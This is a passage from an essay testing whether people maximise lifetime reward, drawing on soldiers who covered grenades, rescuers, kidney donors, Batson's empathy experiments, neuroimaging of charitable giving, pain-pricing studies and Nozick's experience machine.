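Croucher told the story differently five months after the explosion. Morgan (2008), in *I'd do it again says George Cross Marine*, reports that he first jumped on the grenade face down, then flipped over because he knew he would otherwise die. This version sounds more like an impulse that he corrected, while the other sounds like a plan. Even an honest survivor may not remember the order of his thoughts over a few seconds. While a medic was treating him, Croucher also remembered a television drama in which a soldier did the same thing. The drama may have given him the idea, or he may only have thought of it afterwards.

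### What standing back is worth

Suppose a soldier gets 10 points of reward from an ordinary day and can expect to live another 18,000 days, or about 49 years. He would then get 180,000 points over the rest of his life. If he stands back and his friends die, guilt reduces each day's reward by *g* points.

If standing back is safe and covering the grenade is fatal, he has to compare 18,000 × (10 − *g*) with any reward from his last few seconds. Leaving those seconds aside, he should cover it only if *g* is more than 10, which means that guilt would have to outweigh everything good in an average day for the rest of his life.

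Guilt may also fade. If it takes away 30 points a day for the first 1,000 days and 2 a day after that, he has a net loss of 20,000 points in the first period and a net gain of 136,000 in the second, which leaves him 116,000 ahead. A soldier who cared only about the first 1,000 days would choose to die. *Self-Blame and Suicidal Ideation Among Combat Veterans* lists self-blame for a fellow soldier's death among the kinds of guilt that contribute to suicidal thoughts, so for some veterans the loss may be extremely large. But a soldier can't know in advance that he will be one of them, and by covering the grenade he gives up the chance to find out whether the guilt would fade.

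The result changes if standing back is dangerous too, or if he might survive covering the grenade. Let *p* be his chance of surviving if he stands back and *q* his chance if he covers it. He should cover it if 10*q* is greater than (10 − *g*)*p*. The last four columns of this table give his expected reward in thousands of points.

| *p* | *q* | Stands back, no guilt | Stands back, *g* = 4 | Stands back, *g* = 12 | Covers it |
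|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 180 | 108 | −36 | 0 |
| 50% | 5% | 90 | 54 | −18 | 9 |
| 10% | 5% | 18 | 10.8 | −3.6 | 9 |
| 20% | 30% | 36 | 21.6 | −7.2 | 54 |

In the third row, where he will probably die anyway, guilt of just over 5 points a day is enough to make covering the grenade the better choice. In the bottom row he should cover it even if he would feel no guilt, because he is more likely to survive that way. Croucher may have been in roughly this position, with nowhere to hide and a pack full of equipment. If so, what he did was very brave and also consistent with maximising reward. Monsoor's situation was much closer to the top row.

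The table is based on the assumption that a survivor's life is as rewarding as before. Carpenter needed brain surgery and lost a third of his lower jaw, though he also received his country's highest military honour.

Dickey was already lying on the first grenade when he pulled in the second, so he had almost no future reward left to lose. Pulling it in didn't gain him any either, and unless it made his last moments feel better, a reward maximiser would have had no reason to do it. If he wanted the others to live, he had an excellent reason, because the second grenade could still have killed them.

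### Reflex, shame, heaven and friends

Armies generally teach soldiers to shout a warning and take cover from a grenade, and soldiers can't rehearse a fatal act, so training may not explain why some cover the grenade instead. If they did this by simple reflex rather than by choice, they should also do it when it helps nobody, for example when their friends are already behind a wall. Civilians have covered grenades too. Wikipedia's *Falling on a grenade* gives a count of nine people, most of them civilians, who threw themselves on grenades on the first day of the October 7 attacks in Israel. If the count is right, the act doesn't require a soldier's current training, although many Israeli civilians have served in the army.

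A broader habit of protecting people is more plausible, and someone may develop it on purpose. *Situational awareness and situational heroism* describes a man called Frost, who confronted the attacker at London Bridge in 2019. He said that while growing up in South Africa he had taught himself to override his fear when others were in need. Even if he reacted quickly, his reaction served an aim he had held for years.

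Jason Dunham, a Marine who covered a grenade in Iraq in 2004, may also have prepared himself. According to Home of Heroes' *Jason L. Dunham*, his comrades remembered a conversation a few weeks earlier, apparently about whether a helmet could contain a grenade. A staff sergeant had said it would "still mess you up". They later saw the shredded remains of Dunham's helmet. He may have been carrying out a plan, and may have thought it gave him some chance of surviving.

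Another explanation is that the plan feels right at that moment. Under the learning rule from the candy example, the thought of protecting friends gains value each time protecting them turns out well. Someone who dies for a friend can't learn from the lost reward, so no prediction error has lowered that value. Approval Reward might add to it as the soldier imagines what his friends would think. He then chooses the plan with the highest value at that moment and loses 180,000 points. On this account, his choice should depend heavily on what he pictures. He should be more likely to jump if he sees his friends' faces, and less likely if he thinks of his daughter. Reward would have shaped his choice without his maximising it, much as Herd suggests.

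Someone who sacrifices himself from fear of shame should be less willing to do it when nobody would find out. On Carpenter's rooftop, the only other witness might well have died, leaving only Carpenter to judge himself. Someone who only wanted to avoid shame and guilt should also stand back if a pill could make him forget doing so.

Belief in an afterlife changes the calculation by adding reward after death. A soldier who believes he has a 1 per cent chance of a paradise worth more than 18 million points should cover the grenade even in the top row of the table. Believers should therefore cover grenades more often than similar unbelievers, especially if their religion honours such deaths. Medal citations rarely mention a man's beliefs, so they can't be used to test this. In any case, a believer would be aiming at future happiness, not a signal in his brain, because his brain would have stopped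 working.

A soldier who acts from direct concern for his comrades would cover a grenade only if he thought this would protect them and saw no better way. Cooley covered one because he couldn't safely throw it, and Croucher put a pack between himself and the explosion. These details are evidence against a simple reflex, but they don't show whether a soldier acts from concern or from fear of shame. A man who dreads the shame of losing his friends would also look for the best way to save them, and he may well feel concern for them too.

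### Rescuers who say they didn't think

Civilians who rescue strangers usually survive and can describe what they did. In *Risking Your Life without a Second Thought*, Rand and Epstein (2014) collected press interviews with 51 recipients of the Carnegie Hero Medal. The medal is for civilians in the United States and Canada who risk their lives to an extraordinary degree to save someone they aren't responsible for. One recipient was Christine Marty, a 21-year-old student who rescued a woman trapped in a car during a flash flood. She said, "I'm thankful I was able to act and not think about it."

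Volunteers rated the rescuers' statements about their decisions from 1 (fast and intuitive) to 7 (slow and reasoned). For comparison, they rated 25 accounts by people who had followed their intuition and 25 by people who had reasoned carefully, all with good results. The rescuers' statements averaged 2.61, the intuitive group's 2.84 and the careful group's 6.23. Software found words about holding back in about 14 per cent of the rescuers' statements and 40 per cent of the careful group's.

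Most of the rescuers seem to have had some time to think. Rand and Epstein asked another 106 people to estimate how long each rescuer had before it was too late, and in 36 of the 51 cases the typical estimate was at least a minute. Rescuers with more time didn't describe their decisions as more deliberate.

The statements are weaker evidence of what went on in the rescuers' minds. Rand and Epstein acknowledge that some medallists never gave interviews, that memories of frightening events can be wrong, and that people may describe their thinking inaccurately. Modesty probably affects what rescuers say too, because one who told a reporter that he had carefully weighed the risks might sound cold or boastful. People who say they acted on "instinct" may also have done a good deal of thinking. Kermit Kubitz, who tackled a man with a knife in a bakery, used the word about himself but also remembered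 thinking that the man could kill him.

*Dual-process model of courage* instead describes courage as the deliberate weighing of risks, though it allows that urgent acts may be intuitive. This disagreement is partly about how to define courage.

Even if the rescuers did act without thinking, a fast decision can serve any aim. Rand and Epstein suggest that helping becomes automatic because it usually benefits us in everyday life, and that we then sometimes help even when it could kill us. This is similar to the idea that the soldier's plan simply feels right.

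Rescues are also much less deadly than grenades. According to *Psychopathy to Altruism*, 12 of the 94 people who received the medal in 2016 died, or about 13 per cent. With the numbers used for the soldier, a 13 per cent risk of death lowers expected reward by 1.3 points a day. A rescuer would maximise reward by going in if she expected to feel more than 1.3 points of guilt a day for the rest of her life if she stayed out.

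### Giving a kidney to a stranger

*Psychopathy and Pride* points out that deciding to donate an organ usually takes a long time. It suggests that someone who runs into a burning building may just feel little fear, whereas a donor's empathy may gradually outweigh her fear of the operation. A decision this slow can't be a reflex, and the donor is unlikely to have overlooked the harm to herself.

But the loss is small by comparison. Suppose the operation kills one donor in 5,000 and the others get no reward for a month while they recover. The expected loss is then about 36 + 300 = 336 points out of 180,000. An extra fiftieth of a point a day from pride would more than make up for it. A patient maximiser could therefore donate a kidney, as long as she expected to go on feeling pleased about it.

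If so little pride is enough to motivate a donation, it is odd that hardly anyone donates. *Choosing Not to Eat Meat* cites an estimate of about 4,000 such donations in the United States between 2001 and 2022, or roughly one for every 80,000 people. Perhaps most people would get less satisfaction from donating, or they care less about strangers, or they have never considered it.

*Neural and cognitive characteristics of extraordinary altruists* (Marsh and colleagues, 2014) compared the brains of people who had given a kidney to a stranger with those of other people. According to Georgetown University Medical Center's *Brain Structure of Kidney Donors May Make Them More Altruistic*, the researchers scanned 19 donors and 20 other people as they looked at fearful, angry and neutral faces. The donors' right amygdala was larger on average and responded more to fearful faces, and they were better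 at recognising fear. Earlier studies of psychopaths had found the opposite pattern, so Marsh and colleagues propose a continuum of caring, with these donors near one end. A later study, *Increased similarity of neural responses to experienced and empathic distress*, found that the brain's responses to one's own fear of coming pain and to a stranger's were more alike in donors than in other people.

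The scans can't rule out the hedonist explanation that other people's fear hurts donors more and that they give a kidney to stop the hurt. Noticing fear is useful both to someone who wants to help and to someone who wants to feel better. But a person who only wanted relief could stop reading about kidney patients, which is easier than having surgery. Donors' moral views also don't suggest that they're preoccupied with their own feelings. *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists* (Amormino, Ploe and Marsh, 2022) compared 61 donors with 58 similar people and found that donors cared more about preventing harm and about helping people impartially. It found no difference in basic values, such as those about tradition or success.

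### Six kinds of altruist

In *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations*, Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues (2023) compared a much wider group of 347 altruists with 207 other adults. The altruists included 132 people who had given a kidney to a stranger, 68 who had given one to a particular person, liver donors, bone marrow donors, humanitarian aid workers and 27 Carnegie medallists.

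Altruists in five of the six groups scored higher on honesty-humility, a personality trait that includes being unwilling to exploit people. Four groups, including both kinds of kidney donor and the medallists, scored lower on personal distress, which measures how upset people get for themselves in an emergency. This counts somewhat against the theory that altruists help to calm themselves. But someone who stays calm in an emergency could still be bothered for months by the thought of a stranger on dialysis.

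The researchers also asked 275 of the participants to imagine the 100 people closest to them, in order, and to choose between keeping money and giving it up for someone on the list. Economists and psychologists describe the usual pattern with the formula

v = V₀ / (1 + kN),

where v is how much a person will give up, N is the other person's place on the list, and k is how quickly generosity falls with distance. People who had given a kidney to a stranger had a k about a quarter as large as other people's. If V₀ is 80 and k is 0.04, someone will give up 16 for the hundredth person on the list. With a k of 0.01, she will give up 40.

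Liver donors, aid workers and people who had donated a kidney to a specific person also showed a slower fall. The medallists, whose acts most resemble the soldiers', didn't clearly differ from the comparison group, perhaps because they were so few. And a soldier's comrades are near the top of his list, where k makes little difference.

The altruists all took these tests after their good deeds, which may have changed how they saw themselves. Rhoads and colleagues doubt this, partly because the altruists didn't claim to be unusually empathetic. They also asked a cross-section of Americans to predict altruists' personalities. These people expected altruists to be better than average in almost every way, but the altruists weren't, so they probably weren't just describing a stereotype of a good person. Some altruists might still have given unusually humble answers because they were tired of praise.

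*Neural responses underlying extraordinary altruists' generosity for socially distant others* (Rhoads, O'Connell and colleagues, 2023) found that activity in brain regions involved in social decisions tracked how much people valued others' welfare. This could mean that donors find other people's welfare rewarding, which would fit the view that people maximise reward. But Frömer and colleagues' work suggests that such "value" signals may partly measure how well an option fits the person's goal, which for these donors may have been to help.

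### What rare cases can settle

One clear exception would disprove the claim that everyone maximises lifetime reward, and Monsoor is a strong candidate. If he had about five seconds, and the rest of his life was worth 180,000 points, each second would have had to give him as much reward as almost ten ordinary years for his choice to maximise his reward. Otherwise, the life he gave up would have had to be worth less than zero. Even if he misjudged his future, he ended up with less reward than he could have had.

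We can't tell from these cases how common such exceptions are, because nobody counts the soldiers who could have covered a grenade but didn't. The 125 cases would be one in eight if 1,000 soldiers had been in a position to do so, and one in 800 if 100,000 had. The soldiers who didn't cover a grenade weren't necessarily maximising reward either. Some may have frozen, and others may have thought that covering it wouldn't help. The standards for the Medal of Honor may also have changed. *Above and Beyond the Call of Duty* (2025) discusses the view that the medal used to be mainly for killing the enemy and now recognises saving lives.

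Rhoads and colleagues chose altruists for their rarity, so most people's aims may be different. Any difference is one of degree, however, because ordinary people will also give up some money for others. Most living kidney donors give to a particular person rather than a stranger, as in all but 258 of the 5,812 living donations in the United States in 2017.

Those donations are probably a better guide to ordinary motives, but they are harder to interpret. A woman who gives a kidney to her brother can still spend time with him, earns her family's gratitude and no longer has to watch him suffer. Her motive would be clearer if he were about to move abroad for good and would never find out who the donor was.

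## Laboratory experiments on costly helping

A woman who gives her brother a kidney benefits from it herself, and nobody can take those benefits away to see whether she would still donate. In a laboratory, researchers can remove some of the benefits of helping and count how many people still help, though the sacrifices are much smaller.

### Elaine and the electric shocks

The psychologist Daniel Batson has run experiments on costly helping for about four decades. In *Evidence for Altruism*, Batson and Shaw (1991) set out his empathy-altruism hypothesis: feeling empathy for someone creates a desire for that person's benefit as an ultimate goal.

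Batson, Duncan and colleagues tested this in *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* (1981). Each participant, a female student, watched on a screen as another student called Elaine appeared to receive electric shocks at random moments during a memory task. Elaine was an actress on videotape. After two of the ten rounds, she explained that a childhood accident with an electric fence had left her very sensitive to shocks, and the experimenter asked the participant whether she would take Elaine's place.

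Some participants would have to watch the other eight rounds if they refused, which made escape hard. Others had already seen all they had to and could leave, which made escape easy.

Suppose watching one round of Elaine's shocks causes a participant 5 points of distress, and taking Elaine's place would cause her 25 points of pain. If she wants only to end her own distress, she should help when escape is hard, because watching the remaining eight rounds would cause her 40 points of distress. When escape is easy, she should leave, because leaving causes her no distress. But leaving doesn't stop Elaine's shocks, so a participant who wants them to stop has the same reason to help in both cases.

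To vary empathy, the researchers showed each participant a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in, with interests and values very similar to the participant's own or very different. A second experiment kept Elaine the same and varied empathy with a placebo pill. Some participants expected the pill to make them uneasy, so they blamed it for their distress and took their remaining feelings about Elaine to be empathy. Others expected it to make them feel warm and sensitive, so they took their feelings about Elaine to be mainly distress. The table shows the share who agreed to take her place.

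| Participants | Easy escape | Hard escape |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine unlike them (low empathy) | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine like them (high empathy) | 91% | 82% |
| Pill experiment, mainly distress | 33% | 75% |
| Pill experiment, mainly empathy | 83% | 58% |

Easy escape greatly reduced helping among participants who felt little empathy or mainly distress, but not among those who felt empathy. Each percentage comes from only 11 or 12 women, so the fall from 83 to 58 per cent in the last row could easily be chance. But if similarity made no difference, chance would produce a gap as large as that between 18 and 91 per cent only about once in 500 such experiments. Similarity may have affected helping in ways other than by creating empathy, since participants might have disliked Elaine when her views opposed theirs. The pill experiment avoided this problem and gave a similar result.

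*Empathy altruism*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, describes a later version about a student called Carol. Avoiding her was easy if she would stay at home and hard if she would come back to the participant's class in a wheelchair. Again, people helped less when avoidance was easy only if they felt little empathy.

Participants who left the room would still remember Elaine, however. On Byrnes's account, the thought of someone in pain can be unpleasant at any distance, so a participant with strong empathy might have expected to feel bad for days. In *Altruism or psychological escape*, Stocks, Lishner and Decker (2009) tested whether this explained the helping by leading some participants to believe that they would soon forget about the person in need. People with high empathy still helped. Someone who aimed only to end her own distress should have left without helping and let herself forget, just as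 a soldier with that aim should stand back and take a pill to forget having done so.

### Removing one reward at a time

Batson and others went on to test whether people with high empathy help to avoid disapproval, guilt, shame or sadness. They also tested whether these people help for the pleasure of seeing someone's life improve, which comes close to Byrnes's Sympathy Reward. In one of the three experiments in *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991), some participants expected to hear how a young woman was doing if they helped her, while others expected to hear nothing. In the other two, participants learned there was a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance that someone's condition had improved, then chose whether to get an update.

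If people help for the pleasure of good news, they should help less when they will get no news, and want an update more when it is likely to be good. None of the experiments found this pattern. But the experiments only controlled the news, and helpers can feel pleased just from believing that the person they helped is better off. Removing that pleasure would require removing the belief, which would also remove their reason to help.

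Cialdini, Brown and colleagues object in *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship* (1997) that different selfish motives may drive helping in different experiments, so ruling them out one at a time doesn't rule out egoism. But an egoist who relies on this has to assume that whenever an experimenter removes one selfish motive, another takes over and produces about as much helping as before.

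The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments by Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello in which children of about 18 months crossed a room to pick up a clothes peg that an adult had dropped, even if they had to leave a new toy. There is some evidence that rewarding young children for helping weakens their motivation to help afterwards. This doesn't fit the learning rule from the candy example, under which a toy should raise the value of helping, and the value should fall back to where it started, but no lower, when the toys stop. Perhaps the children came to see helping as something they did for toys. The encyclopedia also notes that they may have had other rewards for helping before they came to the laboratory.

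### Seeing oneself in someone else

Cialdini and colleagues also propose that a feeling they call "oneness" explains the helping. When we take another person's point of view, they argue, we come to see part of ourselves in them. Helping that person is then partly helping ourselves, so it isn't selfless.

In their first study, 90 students each imagined that someone they knew, either a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close relative, had just lost their apartment. The students chose how much help they would give. The options included doing nothing, providing an apartment guide, spending a few hours driving around and letting the person stay with them. They also rated their empathic concern, distress, sadness and oneness with the person. Empathic concern predicted helping, but not after the researchers accounted for oneness. Two further studies gave the same result.

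Oneness and empathy both rise as people get closer, so ratings can't easily separate them. If the oneness scale measures closeness more accurately than the empathy ratings do, oneness will seem to explain the helping even when empathy causes it. The students also only imagined what they would do, and taking in a homeless brother may be a family duty whatever one feels.

Batson had already responded to earlier versions of this idea by arguing that people probably don't merge with others in this way, except perhaps in mystical states. He and his colleagues then tested the idea in *Is Empathy-Induced Helping Due to Self-Other Merging?* (1997). Participants heard about a young woman in need and either imagined her feelings or tried to stay objective. Some believed she attended their own university, and others believed she attended a rival one. Imagining her feelings increased helping in both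 cases, and the measures of merging didn't account for the increase.

The dispute matters less for whether people maximise their reward signals than for whether they are altruistic. Cialdini and colleagues say that people merge their identities but not their bodies. A woman who sees herself in Elaine and takes her place still feels the shocks in her own arm, and her own brain produces whatever reward or punishment follows. Oneness might explain why she cares about Elaine's welfare, but if she were aiming at her own reward signal, she would need a further reason to accept the pain.

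### A gift and a tax

Economists ask a similar question about why people give away money they value. A donor might care only about how much a charity receives, whoever provides it. Economists call this pure altruism. Or she might get satisfaction from giving the money herself, which the economist James Andreoni called "warm glow".

Suppose a woman gives a food bank $50 a year, then the government takes $20 from her in tax and passes it on to the same food bank. If she cares only about the food bank's income, she can cut her gift to $30, leaving her and the food bank with as much money as before. If she gives for the warm glow, the tax is no substitute for giving, because she didn't choose to pay it.

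Harbaugh, Mayr and Burghart (2007), in *Neural Responses to Taxation and Voluntary Giving Reveal Motives for Charitable Donations*, compared compulsory and voluntary giving in an fMRI study. They gave 19 women $100 each and showed them a series of possible transfers to a local food bank. Half were compulsory, like a tax, and the women could accept or refuse the others. The experimenters promised not to find out what each woman chose, and carried out one transfer of each kind at the end.

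Activity in the ventral striatum rose when a woman received money and when the food bank did, even if the transfer to the food bank was compulsory. The researchers then used each woman's responses to the compulsory transfers to predict her voluntary gifts. The ten women whose brains responded more to the food bank's gains than to their own accepted 58 per cent of the transfers that cost them money, compared with 31 per cent for the other nine.

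Parts of the striatum were more active during voluntary transfers, and the women rated these about 10 per cent more satisfying. Free choice could explain this by itself, since a woman who dislikes an offer can refuse it and keep her money. When Harbaugh and colleagues adjusted for the money the women saved by refusing, a smaller set of differences remained, and they take these as evidence of warm glow. But they also note that striatal activity is generally greater when people bring about a reward by their own actions. The extra activity may therefore have come mostly from choosing rather than from generosity.

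Economists use "pure altruism" in a weaker sense than Batson does. Their pure altruist gets satisfaction from the food bank's income, but the theory doesn't specify whether she wants the food bank to have the money or wants the satisfaction. The theory of warm glow doesn't specify whether the giver wants the glow, either. A woman may want to be the one who helps and feel a glow when she does, without helping for the sake of the glow, just as Barry's concern for his father gives him a warm feeling that he isn't after.

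### From a brain region to a motive

A year earlier, *Human Fronto-Mesolimbic Networks Guide Decisions about Charitable Donation* (Moll, Krueger and colleagues, 2006) had reported that donating activates some of the same brain regions as receiving money. The 19 participants could each take home up to $128. In some trials they could give up $2 so that an organisation got $5, and in others they could take $2 for themselves. The organisations campaigned on subjects such as abortion, nuclear power and the death penalty. Participants gave up $51 on average. The midbrain and the striatum were active both when they donated and when they took money, and the ventral striatum was more active when they donated.

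In Harbaugh's study the same region also responded to compulsory transfers, when the women weren't deciding anything, so this activity doesn't show that people donate to get it. The activity could be a result of already caring about hungry people. McDougle and colleagues found something like this when a meaningless picture began to produce reward-like responses because it had become a participant's goal.

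Inferring a mental state from activity in a brain region is called reverse inference, and it is weak when many mental states activate the region. Suppose the striatum is active in 90 per cent of people who give for the good feeling, and in 80 per cent of people who give because they care about the charity. If the two kinds of donor are equally common, finding this activity in a donor raises the probability that they gave for the feeling from 50 per cent to only 53 per cent. The real percentages are unknown, but the striatum responds to so many things that they are unlikely to be far apart.

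Moll's participants could also pay to block a cause they disliked, giving up $2 to stop an organisation getting $5. These decisions activated the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes that other studies link with punishment and anger. The participants probably opposed the causes because they thought them wrong, and were angry for the same reason. If we inferred motives directly from brain regions, we would have to say instead that people donate to feel good and oppose causes to feel bad.

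Moll and colleagues also report that people who made more costly donations had more activity in the ventral striatum, with a correlation of 0.58. With only 19 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8. *Neural reward related-reactions to monetary gains for self and charity*, a study of adolescents, replicated only half of Harbaugh's result. Those whose accumbens responded more to their own gains gave slightly less, with a correlation of −0.175, which accounts for about 3 per cent of the differences in giving. Their response to the charity's gains didn't reliably predict how much they gave.

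Reward regions are often active when people give. *Altruistic responses to the most vulnerable involve sensorimotor processes* found activity in the striatum, but it compared giving with rest, which differs from giving in many ways besides generosity. Cutler and Campbell-Meiklejohn (2019) combined 36 studies in *A comparative fMRI meta-analysis of altruistic and strategic decisions to give*. Giving activated reward regions whether or not the giver could expect something back, but the striatum was more active when she could. So the striatum may respond partly to what the giver expects to gain.

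Other people's opinions also affect activity in the ventral striatum. Izuma (2009) scanned 23 people as they chose between donating ¥500 and keeping it, sometimes in front of observers. The region was especially active when participants donated in public, and when they kept the money with nobody watching. Díaz-Gutiérrez, Boone and colleagues (2024), in *Neural asymmetry in aligning with generous versus selfish descriptive norms*, told participants how much others had given. People who moved further towards a generous norm had more activity in this region, while those who moved towards a selfish one had less. Moll and Harbaugh had promised their participants anonymity, which ruled out real approval. Donors could still imagine how pleased their friends would be, which Byrnes thinks is also rewarding.

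### The price of a stranger's pain

In *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making*, Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2014) measured concern for others by asking people to choose between a smaller sum of money with fewer painful electric shocks and a larger sum with more shocks. The participant always got the money, but the shocks went either to the participant or to an anonymous stranger. Most people gave up more money to reduce the stranger's pain than to reduce their own.

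The researchers describe each choice with a formula. Leaving out an adjustment for people's dislike of losses, the value of switching to an option with Δm more money and Δs more shocks is

ΔV = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs,

where κ measures how much the person dislikes causing the shocks. She is indifferent when an extra shock brings her κ / (1 − κ) in money. If we count money in pounds, a κ of 0.2 puts the price of a shock at 25p, and a κ of 0.5 puts it at £1. According to *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, the best model gave each person one κ for her own pain and another for the stranger's.

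Someone who cared only about her own money and pain would have a κ of 0 for the stranger. If reward alone explained why people put a higher price on a stranger's pain than on their own, we would have to assume that hurting a stranger feels worse than being hurt oneself. Crockett's team suggests that participants may instead be playing safe, because they know how much the shock hurts them but it might be unbearable for someone else. On this view, people care about strangers, though not more than about themselves.

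Volz, Welborn and colleagues (2017), in *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making*, repeated the result and added a condition in which their 63 participants could accept shocks themselves so that another person got money. Participants accepted some of these offers, though fewer than in any other condition. Had they wanted only money and comfort for themselves, they would have refused them all. Overall, they ended up with more money and less pain than the other person. Those who gave up the most money to spare a stranger pain weren't especially willing to take shocks to earn a stranger money.

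Batson's participants agreed to take shocks too, but they did it to stop someone else's pain. People may be much more willing to suffer to prevent another person's suffering than to earn a stranger some money. This would also fit what the soldiers did, since their friends were at risk of dying.

### A drug that raises dopamine

Brain scans show only which activity accompanies a choice, but researchers can use drugs to test whether changing the brain's chemistry changes the choice. In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015) gave 86 healthy volunteers a placebo or levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine. In a parallel study, they gave 89 others a placebo or citalopram, an antidepressant that prolongs the action of serotonin. Neither the volunteers nor the researchers running the sessions knew who had received what.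 Each volunteer made 172 choices between money and shocks.

On the placebo, people paid about 10p more per shock to spare a stranger than to spare themselves. On levodopa, this difference was smaller and not statistically significant. Over the whole experiment, people on levodopa gave the stranger about ten more shocks than people on the placebo did. Neither drug changed how strong a shock had to be before people felt pain.

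Levodopa, which raises dopamine across the brain, seems to have made people less kind to strangers. One might expect the opposite if people spare strangers because doing so gives them a burst of dopamine, though the drug could also have made the money more attractive. Crockett and colleagues suggest that levodopa might make people less uncertain about how much the stranger suffers, and so less cautious. They also suggest that it strengthens the brain's response to learning that the shocks will go to somebody else.

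The levodopa result is fragile. The drug had no clear effect on the price volunteers put on either the stranger's pain or their own, only on the difference between the two (p = 0.040). Even that effect was not significant when measured directly from the number of shocks volunteers chose, without the model (p = 0.084). Citalopram had a much larger effect, raising the price of a shock from 35p to 60p for oneself and from 44p to 73p for the stranger, so people's reluctance to cause pain evidently doesn't depend on dopamine alone.

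The drugs were assigned at random, so this is causal evidence that brain chemistry affects how people weigh a stranger's pain against money. It doesn't show what people are aiming for, because a chemical can influence a choice without its effects being the goal. For example, wine may make a man more generous even though he isn't giving money away in order to feel the wine.

### Small sums and actors

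Each generous choice in these experiments cost a volunteer very little on average, because the computer carried out only one of the 172 choices. Giving up £1 in a single choice lowered her expected payment by about 0.6p. She may have treated every choice as if it were the one that counted, as she should, but she may also have enjoyed feeling generous at almost no cost.

People give up nothing when the stakes are imaginary. In the online version in *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity*, where the stakes were imaginary, people chose fewer shocks and less money in 46 per cent of trials when the shocks were for a stranger, and in 37 per cent when the shocks were for themselves. But *What we say and what we do* found that people were more selfish when the money and shocks were real than when they were imaginary.

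*Moral Chivalry* used larger sums. Participants started with £20 and could spend up to £1 in each of 20 trials to protect someone from a shock. The experimenters would multiply whatever was left by up to ten, so a participant who spent nothing could earn as much as £200. That is a lot of money to a student, but tiny compared with what the soldier gives up.

Participants also have to believe that someone else will really be shocked. In *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation* (2025), the person supposedly receiving the shocks was working with the researchers, much as Elaine was an actress. A participant who guesses this can keep all the money without hurting anyone, so the researchers will underestimate her concern for others. Guessing that Elaine is acting could have the opposite effect, because a participant might volunteer to take Elaine's place just to impress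 the experimenter, and the researchers would then overestimate the participant's concern.

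## What people say they would choose

Researchers can't ask volunteers to die for a stranger or offer them a lifetime of perfect experiences, but they can describe both choices in a survey and count the answers. These answers are weaker evidence than choices with real consequences, because respondents don't have to act on them.

### A lifetime in a tank

The best-known imaginary offer is the experience machine. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, describes neuropsychologists who can stimulate a woman's brain so that she feels as if she is writing a great novel or making a friend while she floats in a tank. She picks two years of experiences from a large library, comes out briefly to pick the next two years, and believes while she is inside that everything is really happening. Other people can have machines too, so nobody needs her to stay outside. In a 1989 version, she enters for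 life, forgets having entered, and can add random events to keep some uncertainty.

If she cared only about felt experience, she should accept. Nozick expects people to refuse, and concludes that other things matter to them too. He suggests that we want to write the novel, not just seem to, and to be brave or kind, which someone in a tank is not. He also imagines a machine that would first make her brave, and another that would produce in the world whatever she would have achieved. He thinks people would still object, because the machines would be living their lives for them.

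In another of his examples, which involves no machine, a man is proud of his art and happy with his family, but his friends secretly sneer at his work, his partner is unfaithful and his children detest him. Few of us would want this life for our own children, however pleasant it felt. The man enjoys his family life because he believes they love him, and he wants that to be true. He is aiming at objects, like the diner who would feel cheated if her friends turned out to be actors.

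The machine offers experiences, not the reward signal itself. Someone who aims at the conditions for reward should want the machine, because it supplies the taste of pizza and the sound of laughter. Someone who aims at the signal should want it only if those experiences activate her reward circuit more than her own life does, and she might prefer an electrode. If she believes the machine would give her more reward, refusing it is therefore evidence against both aims. Accepting it doesn't show that she wants the signal, because she may want the experiences.

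Nozick also thinks that most people would prefer a life that gets steadily happier to one that gets less happy, even if the second contained slightly more happiness in total. The volunteers who preferred pots with a happy ending chose similarly, and Vestergaard and Schultz treated that as a mistake. The choice needn't be a mistake if people care about the shape of their lives, but they still get less in total than they could have.

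### Waking up in Monaco

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard (2010) reversed the offer. In his story, as The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, a man in sunglasses comes to your door and says that someone plugged your brain into an experience machine by mistake, so your whole life so far has been a computer program. He asks whether you would like to be unplugged. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) reports that De Brigard put this to undergraduates who had never studied philosophy, with 24 students for each version of the story.

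When the story gave no details of their real life, 54 per cent of the students wanted to return to it. This fell to 13 per cent when the story said they were really in a maximum-security prison, and was 50 per cent when it said they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

Many more students should have chosen the prison if they cared only about contact with reality, and most should have chosen Monaco if they cared only about pleasant experiences. De Brigard attributes the results to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) illustrates this bias with an experiment in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random. Only about 10 per cent accepted an offer to swap, though about half should have received the one they liked less.

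Psychologists think that people give a loss roughly twice the weight of an equal gain. Suppose a woman values her present life at 100 and life in the machine at 150. If she counts the loss of her present life double, switching is worth 150 − 200 = −50 to her, so she refuses. If she then learns that she is already in a machine, and that her real life would be worth 150, she refuses to leave by the same calculation.

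De Brigard's results are suggestive, but the samples are so small that the difference between 54 and 50 per cent is one student. Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that De Brigard's story also doesn't remove status quo bias, because it makes the machine the status quo. The philosopher Basil Smith suggested another reason to stay, that leaving the machine means losing one's friends and home. Wanting to keep these isn't an irrational attachment to the familiar. But the friends in De Brigard's story are simulations, so students who stayed to keep them either valued the experience of friendship or regarded simulated friends as people.

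### What is best for Boris?

Dan Weijers tried to write a fairer version. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2014), he reports first giving Nozick's own story to 79 first-year students, 66 of whom (84 per cent) chose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* compares this figure with De Brigard's 13 per cent. That comparison understates the appeal of reality, because De Brigard's figure comes from the students who were told they would wake up in prison.

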